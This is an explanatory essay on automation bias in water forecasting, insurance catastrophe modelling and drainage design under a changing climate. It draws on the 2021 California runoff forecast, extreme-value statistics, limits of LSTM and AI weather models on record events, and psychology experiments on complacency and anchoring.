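# Automation bias in water allocation, insurance pricing and infrastructure planning as the climate changes

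## What automation bias is, and why a changing climate makes it matter

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other available information, even when the output is wrong. Psychologists first studied it among pilots, and later among doctors. Water agencies, insurers and civil engineers also routinely act on computed numbers. A runoff forecast can determine how much water a district may store, a simulated loss helps set the price of a home policy, and a rainfall table determines the width of a storm drain. The tools behind these numbers are fitted to records of past weather, which climate change is making a poorer guide to future conditions.

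In April 2021 the California Department of Water Resources issued a median forecast of 5.7 million acre-feet of spring and early summer runoff from two key regions, but only 3.5 million arrived. (The outcome is equally likely to be above or below a median forecast; an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Dry soil had soaked up much of the melting snow. The California State Auditor's audit, *Department of Water Resources* (2023), criticised the agency for using an equation that relied heavily on historical weather and had no input for soil moisture. The department generally disagrees with the audit. Some of the people who acted on the forecast had no legal choice, and others had tried to correct it, so this is not a plain case of automation bias.

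### The basic terms

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Reliance alone is usually sensible. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note that most research finds clinicians perform better overall when they use a decision support system. Such a system is software that turns data into forecasts, scores or recommendations for a person who decides. It can also introduce new errors, which its users often fail to recognise.

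An older definition, by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, comes closer to the mechanism. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their view that people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, people use the output as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, instead of searching for information, so they may not read contrary evidence even when it is already in a file or an inbox.

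Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when a reservoir operator releases stored water because the forecast predicts snowmelt that never comes. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an insurer accepts a house at the edge of dry woodland because the screening software raised no wildfire warning. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no bad instruction to trace.

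Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it has usually worked. A drainage engineer who has used one rainfall table for twenty years without a flooded street may stop checking when its data end. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention. This is more typical of a dam's control room during a storm than of a design office, where an engineer may spend weeks on one problem. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites work that also found the bias in single-task settings, and points to the difficulty of verifying the output as a possible cause. Estimates of the loss from a hurricane that has not happened are especially hard to verify.

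The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate suggestions from AI, cites the finding that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans overall. An example is a water manager who throws out a forecasting model after one bad year and falls back on a rule of thumb that does worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of how people and AI systems work together, places aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a spectrum and says automation bias is often the more dangerous. That ranking is doubtful for a dam above a city. *Weathering water extremes and cognitive biases in a changing climate*, by Garcia, Yu and colleagues, recounts that a trial court found the engineers of two dams above Brisbane had disregarded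 forecast information before the flood of January 2011. The case later went to appeal. An override, meaning a person's decision to depart from what the model or rule gives, can therefore either correct an error or cause one.

### What a changing climate adds

Water engineers have long planned on the assumption of stationarity, which Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, define as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability. Under this assumption, rivers rise and fall from year to year, but a flood of a given size is as likely in 2030 as it was in 1960, so an engineer needs only a long enough record to estimate its chance. Nonstationarity is a change over time in the statistical properties of a process such as rainfall or river flow. When a process is nonstationary, a longer record may only add more years from a climate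 that no longer exists.

A model's baseline is the stretch of record to which it is fitted, and extrapolation is using the model under conditions outside the range of that baseline. These choices have long consequences in water planning because the works are meant to last for decades. In 2008, Milly and colleagues put the world's spending on water infrastructure at more than half a trillion US dollars a year and argued that the planning behind it was out of step with climate science. In their account, planners knew about climate change, but the profession had been slow to alter its methods.

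Complacency is a particular concern because people come to trust a tool over years of good service, and a shift in the climate can make it less accurate long before they stop trusting it. The tool may give no sign that this has happened. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which deals with diagnostic software, describes a usually reliable system that meets a case unlike its training data and makes a confident, wrong prediction, which a busy clinician does not question. A runoff equation similarly returns a number for whatever snow and rain figures a forecaster enters, however unusual the year. The medical argument is a warning about what could happen, and no experiment on water forecasters supports extending it to them.

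The usual safeguard against a bad output is an experienced person who can see that it looks wrong. A changing climate can weaken this safeguard more than conditions in the cockpit or the clinic do. Garcia and colleagues point out that designers fitted reservoirs and their operating rules to past hydrology, and that operators also build their mental shortcuts from past experience. The model and the person checking it may then share a baseline, and a figure that is wrong for the new climate can look normal to someone who learned the trade in the old one. In such conditions, an expert's agreement with the model is weaker evidence than it used to be, and an independent source of information, such as a soil moisture reading or a second forecast built another way, is more useful.

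### Three kinds of decision

In water allocation, state and federal agencies, irrigation districts and dam operators decide how much water to store, release or deliver, and to whom, often under conditions set by a regulator. They receive a forecast of runoff or river flow, commonly a median and a range that has a stated probability of containing the outcome. Some forecasters use a statistical formula, and others simulate rain, snow and soil. In flood forecasting, according to *Community HydroAgent* (2026), experienced forecasters usually evaluate and adjust a hydrological model's output before they issue a warning. People who later use a forecast, such as the manager of an irrigation district, may see only the published figure. Machine learning is also increasingly used in water management, and *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) lists its use in forecasting water demand and in managing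 irrigation, reservoirs and dams.

Insurers decide whether to cover a property, what to charge, and how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy. Underwriters accept or decline individual risks, while actuaries set the rates, which in many places need a regulator's approval. Much of their information comes from catastrophe models, software that simulates many possible disasters and estimates the insured loss from each. Premiums usually include the average annual loss, which is the expected yearly loss across the simulated events. For a single house, an underwriter may instead receive a machine-learning score, such as a vendor's wildfire rating based on aerial photographs and past claims.

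Infrastructure planners must decide how wide to make a pipe, how high to set a bridge deck and where to draw the edge of a flood zone. A city or transport agency sets the standard, and consulting engineers do the calculations to meet it. The engineers often start from a published table of the rainfall depth expected for a storm of a given duration and return period. The return period is the inverse of an event's yearly probability, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year. Design software may load the table's values by default, so that the engineer sees the fields already filled in.

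The three sectors differ in how long a mistake lasts. California revises its runoff forecast every month from February to May, and a home insurer can usually reprice at the next renewal. A storm drain stays in the ground for decades, and once it is buried, nobody has occasion to reconsider the figure used to set its diameter.

Many of these tools are not AI in the current sense. The forecasting model California used in 2021 was a statistical equation, and a rainfall table is a document. Automation bias still applies to them, because it concerns how people treat an output, whatever produced it. Bengio and colleagues note that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, using automated systems without AI, found that people overlooked problems the system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal analysis, reports that research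 on the bias began in aviation, spread to health care, bail decisions and the military, and only recently reached public administration.

Water, insurance and civil engineering are not on that list, and few studies have looked directly for automation bias in them. It is reasonable to expect the effect there because it occurs in so many other fields, but its size can't be inferred from them. Bengio and colleagues also report that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. The concept applies least clearly to printed tables, since an engineer who trusts one may be deferring more to the government agency that published it than to any automation.

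### Telling the bias apart from other reasons to follow a model

In a laboratory, researchers can catch the bias in the act. They ask for a person's judgment, show the system's output, and ask again. The measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* takes from the review by Goddard and colleagues counts the cases in which an accurate first judgment gives way to an erroneous output. Agencies and insurers seldom write down what their staff thought before the model ran, so a real case needs a rougher test. Four conditions have to hold:

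1. The output was wrong.
2. Contrary information was at hand.
3. The person was free to depart from the output.
4. The person followed it anyway.

The first condition is hard to judge because these outputs are probabilities. Runoff will fall outside a sound 80% range in about one year out of five, and a 100-year flood can arrive the year after an engineer has correctly estimated its chance. A single surprise is therefore weak evidence that an output was wrong. Repeated errors in the same direction, or a known cause that the model leaves out, are stronger evidence. To avoid judging in hindsight, the second condition requires that the information was available to the person before the decision and clear enough to act on. A person can also follow an output without adopting it exactly, as when an engineer adds a token margin to an outdated rainfall figure although the available evidence supports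 a much larger one.

The third condition does the most to distinguish automation bias from other errors, because the person may have had a legal duty to use the number. El Dorado Irrigation District runs a hydropower project in the hills above Sacramento under a licence that ties the flow it must leave in its streams to the state's median forecast. When the 2021 forecast was too high, the district had to let water pass that it would otherwise have stored. It would have had to do so even if its managers had completely distrusted the forecast. Training in critical thinking would not help in such a case, which calls for a better-drafted licence.

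Commercial incentives are a less visible limit on the freedom to depart from a model. Suppose an underwriter suspects that a storm model understates the risk on a stretch of coast. If rivals price from similar models, charging more may send customers elsewhere. An underwriter who therefore charges the modelled price has not been misled by the model, and will keep charging it as long as departing from the model costs more than following it.

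The remaining alternative explanation is that the forecasters lacked a better tool. In March 2021 a federal forecasting office told California's forecasters by email that its figures were lower, probably because its model accounted for the unusually dry soil. The California State Auditor found that the department's staff then tried to adjust their model for soil moisture but struggled, likely because its design did not allow for such data. Since the staff were trying to correct the model's output, they were not deferring to it blindly, and at that point the lack of a better tool explains more than misplaced trust does. It does not explain why the department was still using that model.

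These explanations can overlap, and organisations contribute to all of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their procedures and training, and that such choices can themselves embed automation bias. It bases this on a comparison of two American military air-defence systems. An agency that requires staff to justify every override in writing, but not to justify accepting the model's output, teaches them not to override it, even though they are formally allowed to.

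Even a case that meets all four conditions does not prove automation bias. A forecaster may have weighed the contrary evidence against a model with a long record of success and reasonably sided with the model. From outside, that decision looks the same as one made by a forecaster who never read the evidence. Telling the two apart requires notes made at the time or testimony about how the forecaster reached the decision.

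## How a model fitted to the past fails when the climate shifts

To fit a model, an analyst adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its output matches a historical record as closely as possible. The parameters then usually stay fixed until someone refits the model. A shift in the climate can cause errors by changing the relationship that the parameters describe, as when drier soil takes up more of the snowmelt, or by bringing inputs larger than any in the record, such as a storm of unprecedented intensity. Both problems can affect regressions, extreme-value distributions and neural networks, but some of the resulting errors are much easier to notice than others.

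### Regressions of runoff on snow and rain

The simplest seasonal runoff forecast is a linear regression. For each past year, forecasters collect the water stored in the snowpack on a fixed date (S), the rain since autumn (P) and the runoff that followed (Q). They then choose the values of a, b and c that make the squared errors as small as possible in the equation

Q = a + bS + cP + error

The coefficient b is roughly the share of the snowpack that reached the river in the past. If b is 0.6, a snowpack holding 500 mm of water adds 300 mm to the forecast, and the equation treats the other 200 mm as a normal loss to evaporation and soil. If the soil absorbs 80 mm more than usual after a hot, dry autumn, only 220 mm reaches the river and the forecast for the snowmelt is 36% too high. The error can't be detected from the inputs, because S and P are both correct. California's 2021 equation could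 make this kind of error.

Warming also affects the coefficients in other ways. More of the winter's precipitation falls as rain and runs off before spring, and a longer warm season gives plants and air more time to take up water. If dry soil and thin snowpacks tended to occur together in the old record, b also includes part of the effect of soil moisture. It will then be wrong when a warmer climate produces dry soil under a normal snowpack, even though the physics of snowmelt hasn't changed. Adding a term for soil moisture helps only if the record contains enough dry years to estimate its coefficient.

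The published range can fail along with the median. Forecasters often derive the range from the equation's errors in the fitting years, so an 80% range reflects how accurate the equation was under the old conditions. A user who distrusts the median but trusts the range is still assuming that those conditions hold.

### How runoff errors become supply errors

Hydrologists commonly judge a runoff model by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score that is 1 for a perfect match with observed flow and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average. A model can score highly despite a serious fault. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same synthetic runoff record. One conserved water and scored 0.97, while the other lost 15% of its incoming water to a sink that did not appear in its outputs and still scored 0.93, well above the 0.75 threshold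 for "very good" in a widely cited guideline.

Such faults matter more once the simulated flow is used to calculate how much water a reservoir can supply. *Neglecting hydrological errors can severely impact predictions of water resource system performance* traced these faults through a chain of models for two Australian catchments, from simulated rainfall to runoff to reservoir storage. In one catchment, leaving out the runoff model's errors overstated the yield by about 15% to 55%. The actual risk of running out of water was then about 2 to 30 times what the reservoir's design assumed. The runoff model's efficiency was about 0.7, a score that would not normally alarm a reviewer. Because this result comes from one catchment, it shows how large the effect can be but gives little evidence of how common it is.

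Modelers usually correct simulated flows against observations. One standard method, quantile mapping, ranks the simulated flows for each calendar month and replaces each one with the observed flow of the same rank for that month. The corrected flows have the right distribution for the historical period, but the order of wet and dry spells still comes from the simulation. *Bias Correction of Hydrologic Projections Strongly Impacts Inferred Climate Vulnerabilities* tested the method in a model of California's reservoirs, canals and groundwater banks, comparing runs on simulated flows with a run on observed ones. Even modest errors in the flows strongly affected estimates of water availability and irrigation districts' finances, and bias correction could itself distort those estimates. Districts in California store water underground during short winter storms and pump it out in droughts, so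 an error in a few flood days can change the supply calculated for a later dry year. The comparison used a recent historical period, so these errors were present before any further change in the climate.

### Extreme-value distributions and the arithmetic of return periods

To estimate the size of a rare storm or flood, engineers take the largest value from each year of record and fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The general form is

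F(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

where F(x) is the probability that a year's maximum does not exceed x. The location μ sets where the distribution sits, the scale σ sets its spread, and the shape ξ controls how quickly very large values become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula simplifies to the Gumbel distribution, F(x) = exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}. A stationary model keeps all three parameters constant.

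The yearly probability of exceeding a design level x is p = 1 − F(x). If the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an exceedance is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has a 39.5% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years (1 − 0.99^50). If the true yearly probability is 2%, the chance over 50 years is 63.6% (1 − 0.98^50). Designers may have expected a culvert to go its first 50 years without such a flood, but at the higher probability the culvert will more likely than not be exposed to one.

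It is hard to tell from experience which of the two probabilities is right. Over 30 years, the chance of seeing no such flood is 74% if the yearly probability is 1%, and 55% if it is 2%. An engineer could therefore use an outdated figure for most of a career without seeing evidence that it is wrong.

A modest shift in the location is enough to double the risk. Take an invented site where the yearly maximum of daily rainfall follows a Gumbel distribution with a location of 60 mm and a scale of 15 mm. The 100-year rainfall is 129 mm. Now let the location rise by 2 mm a decade, which turns μ into a function of time:

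μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t

After 50 years the location parameter is 70 mm, and the yearly probability of exceeding 129 mm has risen from 1% to 1.9%, so the 100-year storm has become roughly a 52-year storm. Because p differs from year to year, the chance of at least one exceedance over the 50 years is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or about 51%.

Engineers must estimate the extra parameter μ₁ from the same short record, which adds uncertainty. With 60 years of maxima from this site and a standard deviation of about 19 mm, the standard error of the average maximum is about 2.5 mm if they assume a constant climate. If they fit a straight line by least squares instead, the standard error is about 4.9 mm at the end of the record and 8.9 mm when they extend the line 30 years further. The slope has a standard error of 1.4 mm a decade, so a true trend of 2 mm a decade would often fail a conventional significance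 test. More efficient fitting methods reduce these errors somewhat, but the uncertainty still grows as the line extends beyond the data.

These figures also rest on the assumptions that the trend is linear and that only the location parameter, μ, changes. If warming strengthens the heaviest storms more than ordinary ones, the scale parameter, σ, increases too, and a model that shifts only μ underestimates the largest storms. Allowing σ to vary adds another uncertain parameter.

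### Rainfall-runoff networks that level off

The neural network that hydrologists use most to predict runoff is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It takes a sequence of daily weather data, often a year long, updates its internal memory cells at each step, and produces a runoff figure. Training adjusts its many weights to reduce the error across many catchments at once. The weights then stay fixed, and none corresponds to a physical quantity that an engineer could check, such as the soil's capacity to hold water.

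An LSTM of the usual design cannot predict runoff above a fixed ceiling, however much rain falls. Its final output is a weighted sum, y = b + Σwᵢhᵢ, in which each internal value hᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so y cannot exceed b + Σ|wᵢ|. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated this ceiling for LSTMs trained on 196 Swiss catchments. It averaged 73 mm of runoff a day. The training data included 66 days above that level, one of them at 183 mm, so the networks could not have reproduced some of the floods they were trained on.

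The team then chose 201 days of heavy rain in 25 of the catchments and replaced the observed rainfall with the Swiss weather service's estimates for 50-, 100- and 300-year storms. The LSTMs' highest runoff was 60 mm a day, from 304 mm of rain. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days, far beyond anything realistic, did not raise that maximum. In the three events with the most runoff, going from the 50-year to the 300-year storm increased the rain by 39% but the LSTMs' runoff by only 6%. In a hybrid model, where a network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, runoff rose by 51%. Hydrologists generally expect a larger share of rain to run off in bigger storms as the ground fills up, but in the LSTMs that share fell.

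The ceiling explains only part of this. In most of the one-day storms, the network's input gate, which controls how much new information enters the memory cells, blocked much of the signal from the extreme rain. A network with four times as many internal units, trained on American catchments as well, reached 110 mm a day, well below the 299 mm maximum in its training data.

The LSTMs showed little sign of trouble on ordinary days. Their median efficiency in the test years was 0.84, against 0.79 for the hybrid, so a manager choosing by average score would have picked the model with a ceiling on its predictions. The design-storm test is limited, however, because the storms never happened and there is no observed runoff to compare with the predictions. The team also changed the rainfall without changing the temperature or sunshine that would accompany it.

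Tests that withhold real floods from training give a milder result. According to Baste and colleagues, Frame and colleagues (2022) found that an LSTM beat one conventional model on the most extreme American floods and was only slightly worse than another, while hybrid models did better by varying margins in later studies. Li and colleagues, however, cite the same 2022 work to support the view that LSTMs degrade more than well-calibrated conventional models. These tests therefore do not settle which kind of model is safer. The evidence for a ceiling on an LSTM's predictions is stronger, because the ceiling follows from the network's equations.

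Li and colleagues also tested a publicly released flood-forecasting LSTM on artificial weather. When they scaled the largest storms up to ten times their size, the model produced only 35 mm of runoff from 526 mm of added rain, or 7%, though the catchment's soil could hold only 320 mm. A simple reference model that conserves water exactly produced between 56% and 100%. Over two years without rain, the LSTM's runoff stayed at about 0.3 mm a day instead of declining. Warming reduced its runoff, as it should, but in one example the reduction was less than half that in the reference model. The researchers ran the network as an average catchment with some substitute inputs, so these are not results for the full operational forecasting system.

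The 22 conventional, process-based models, which simulate water moving through snow, soil and rivers, did only slightly better overall than the seven AI-based models, passing 76% of the physics tests that applied to them compared with 74%. In one test of particular interest to water agencies, Li and colleagues withdrew 380 mm of water for human use over ten years, and in 20 of the 27 models no term of the water budget changed. Replacing a neural network with a physical model removes the ceiling that Baste and colleagues found, but the physical model must still be tested under conditions outside the historical record.

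### AI weather models on record-breaking events

Runoff forecasts also depend on the weather forecasts fed into them, and the evidence from 2026 on those weather forecasts is disputed. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the training data. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

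Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over the whole year. But HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, and the same pattern held in 2018. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the old maximum.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the earlier test each gave a single value and were trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or a record 40°C, their best forecast is 38°C, which is too low if the record is broken. HRES is a single physical simulation and may forecast 40°C. Testing only on days when a record was broken therefore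 favours HRES.

To avoid this, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, or sets of many forecasts, for heat over land in 2022. For record-breaking heat three days ahead, two AI ensembles improved on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by 24% and 21% on the Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts. Across lead times, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The size of the advantage depends on the reference data. Results were mixed against one widely used reconstruction of past weather, but the AI ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% and 7% at three days.

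The averaging effect probably explains much of the deficit that Zhang and colleagues found, but perhaps not all. When they compared only cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, which avoids selecting by outcome, HRES still did better, though on far fewer cases. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, but they show that, for heat in 2022, any such limits did not make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one. Neither team tested extreme rainfall, which matters most for dams and drains.

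Zhang and colleagues noted in a May 2026 presentation that AI models predict a tropical cyclone's track more accurately than HRES, but its intensity less accurately than operational physics-based forecasts. Their paper also cites an experiment with FourCastNet, another AI weather model, whose cyclone forecasts improved substantially when the training data included storms of the relevant kind. This suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the training data, and that more examples of strong storms, possibly simulated ones, could narrow it. Erich Fischer, a co-author, told Carbon Brief, in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the results were a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Running both kinds of model side by side is a sensible precaution even if Wessel and colleagues are right about heat.

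### How long a shift can go undetected

A water planner may wait decades to learn whether a whole system has changed. Chen and Herman (2024), in *Detection Time for Nonstationary Reservoir System Performance*, estimated this wait by simulating eight reservoirs in California's Sacramento and San Joaquin basins. They ran all 3,492 combinations of 97 climate scenarios and 36 land-use scenarios to the end of the century, keeping the reservoirs' operating rules unchanged.

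For every year they compared the latest 30 years of performance with 1951–2000, using a statistical test with a 5% threshold. They tracked the reliability of supply, defined as water pumped from the river delta relative to its historical median, and the volume of reservoir releases above the safe limit downstream. The results differed sharply:

| | Supply reliability | Flood releases |
|---|---|---|
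| Scenarios with a significant worsening at the end of the century | 73.2% | 12.9% |
| Scenarios with no detection at any time | 14.6% | 65.1% |

The median first detection of a decline in supply came in 2058, and more severe declines tended to be detected earlier. Flood detections were intermittent because large floods are rare and irregular, so a cluster of them can trigger the test and then drop out of the 30-year window. Repeating a test every year also produces more false alarms than its 5% threshold suggests, which helps explain why many more scenarios had a flood detection at some point than at the end.

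The dates are less certain than they look. Most of the variation in them came from the choice of climate model, and the simulated historical floods were larger than those calculated from recent observed flows. The difference between water supply and floods is more robust, since researchers widely recognise that changes in extremes are hard to detect. Anyone who keeps the current model until the data prove it wrong may therefore have to wait until around the middle of the century for water supply, and may not have that proof for floods within the life of the structure, even if the risk has risen.

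### The dispute over stationarity

In 2008, Milly and colleagues argued that planners could no longer assume stationarity and should instead use probability models that change over time and draw on climate projections.

Demetris Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari objected in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015) that stationarity is a property of a mathematical model, so nature cannot be stationary or nonstationary. In their view, a change over time justifies a nonstationary model only if the analyst can describe that change as a predictable function of time, including in the future. A line fitted to past data does not meet that standard. They also stressed persistence, the tendency of wet years to follow wet years and dry years to follow dry ones over decades. A stationary process with strong persistence can produce what looks like a trend in a 50-year record and later reverse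 it.

In *Stationarity is undead* (2015), Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby recommended keeping stationary models as the benchmark unless there is a well-understood mechanism for change. Records of extremes are so short that sampling error can obscure the difference between a stationary model and one with a trend. Adding parameters makes the estimates still more uncertain, and a trend with no physical explanation may give worse results outside the fitting period.

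At the invented rainfall site, either the trend model or the stationary estimate can be more accurate, depending on the size of the true trend. Thirty years after the end of the 60-year record, an estimate from the trend model's fitted line has a typical error of 8.9 mm. If the true trend is 2 mm a decade, the stationary estimate is too low by 11.9 mm because it is centred on the middle of the record. Sampling error brings its typical error to about 12.2 mm, so the trend model is more accurate. If the true trend is 1 mm a decade, the stationary estimate's typical error falls to about 6.4 mm, and it is more accurate than the trend model even though the climate is changing. The engineers cannot tell from the record alone which case they are in, because the standard error of the slope is larger than the difference between the two trends.

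Milly and colleagues therefore establish that planners cannot take a constant climate for granted, but their critics are persuasive that this does not show a trend fitted to a local record will give a better design figure. The critics' argument is weaker as a defence of existing practice. Persistence means that a record contains less independent information than its length suggests, so a stationary model that allows for it should have a wider error band than the standard calculation gives. Physics can also supply some of the mechanism that Serinaldi and Kilsby ask for. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, which is a reason to expect heavier downpours even where a single rain gauge shows no significant trend. River floods also depend on soil, snow and land use, so the expected change in them is often less clear.

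An engineer who keeps a stationary estimate for these reasons and widens its margin has made a defensible judgment. Keeping both the estimate and its original margin, without checking which years the estimate came from, is closer to automation bias.

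## Why people accept a wrong output

An engineer can know that a rainfall estimate is decades old and still use it without checking. Experiments with students, pilots and doctors suggest that people accept wrong outputs because they stop watching a system that usually works, adjust too little from the number it gives them, lose the skills they would need to challenge it, or come to feel that it shares their responsibility. The experiments measure errors more directly than reasons, so the evidence that people accept wrong outputs is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

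### Attention moves elsewhere

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people busy with other tasks were worse at catching an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant. A few dozen volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch the faults it missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges did well in both conditions.

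In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined such results with research on automation bias. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found that both affect experts as well as novices.

The best-known experiment on automation bias is in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers in two groups. Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results of what appears to be the same experiment.

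The students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, the aid announced each event and which button to press. Across 100 events, it failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

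| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid stayed silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for those without it. They also followed 65% of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. A belief that the aid was infallible does not explain this, because on average they put its reliability at about 82%, below the actual 94%.

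Skitka and colleagues say in the abstract of their 1999 paper that people without the aid performed better. That is true for the events the aid got wrong, but in the NASA report the aided students did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. These figures imply that, if people kept behaving the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it got about 20% of events wrong. A tool's error rate can rise past such a level without any change in its design if the conditions around it change.

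Later experiments suggest that some people who follow a wrong instruction never check the other instruments, some see the conflict and discount it, and some look at the correct reading without taking it in. Similarly, a forecaster may open the email with the lower figure and not notice that it contradicts the model.

### The output becomes an anchor

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first number one sees. Researchers who study advice often describe a person's final estimate as a weighted average:

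final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

A weight w of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. About half of the predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. In a regression over all 560 assisted estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI predictions had a weight of 0.44.

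Giving an AI's prediction about half the weight is sensible when it and the expert's own estimate are independent and equally good. But the experts still moved towards the AI's prediction when it was poor, although they moved less. Suppose a water forecaster in April 2021 had privately expected 4 million acre-feet and gave equal weight to California's median forecast of 5.7 million. The forecaster would have corrected the model down to 4.85 million, which was still far above the 3.5 million that arrived.

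The pathology researchers also counted how often experts' estimates crossed a threshold of 25% tumour content, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 cases (7%), an expert first placed a sample on the correct side of the threshold, then moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI prediction. In 29 cases, the AI led an expert to correct an error. Yet on average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether the exact percentage matters or only the threshold. Water managers face the same problem when an allocation changes at a fixed runoff figure.

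The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong predictions that misled an expert must be higher. On the other hand, some estimates near the threshold would have changed sides after two weeks even without the AI, and nobody repeated the task without it to measure how many.

A ten-second countdown did not make reversals more frequent, but it raised the average error in those cases from about 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Experience gives only partial protection, however, as Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms.

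Correcting an output also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Accepting a default value in design software takes no effort, while replacing it may mean finding new data and explaining the change to a client.

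### Skill fades without practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation usually leaves people with the hardest part of the job. The machine does the routine work, and the operator must step in when something unusual happens. But operators keep their skills by doing routine work, so automation takes away the practice they need for emergencies. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

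The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was 6% lower three months after they began using it. Other things, including the patients, may have changed in that time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the whole decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects further reports of lost skill and reduced vigilance. It argues that the greatest concern is people still learning, because they may never acquire the knowledge needed to take over from the AI.

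Runoff forecasters need to know how much water a given snowpack should produce after a dry autumn. A forecaster who has built estimates by hand has some sense of how much water dry soil can absorb, but a successor who has only run the software may see nothing odd in a figure that leaves this out. Warming makes this loss of skill more serious, because unusual years become more common while fewer people have practised dealing with them.

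Working with a skewed tool may also distort the user's own judgment. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people online decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They answered, saw an AI system's advice, and answered again. One version of the system was trained on balanced data, and another on data in which dengue was far too common, as in records from an outbreak. With the skewed version, participants were worse at judging when to rely on the advice. The skew also reinforced their tendency to give too little weight to how rare a disease is. With the balanced version, they relied on the advice more appropriately over time.

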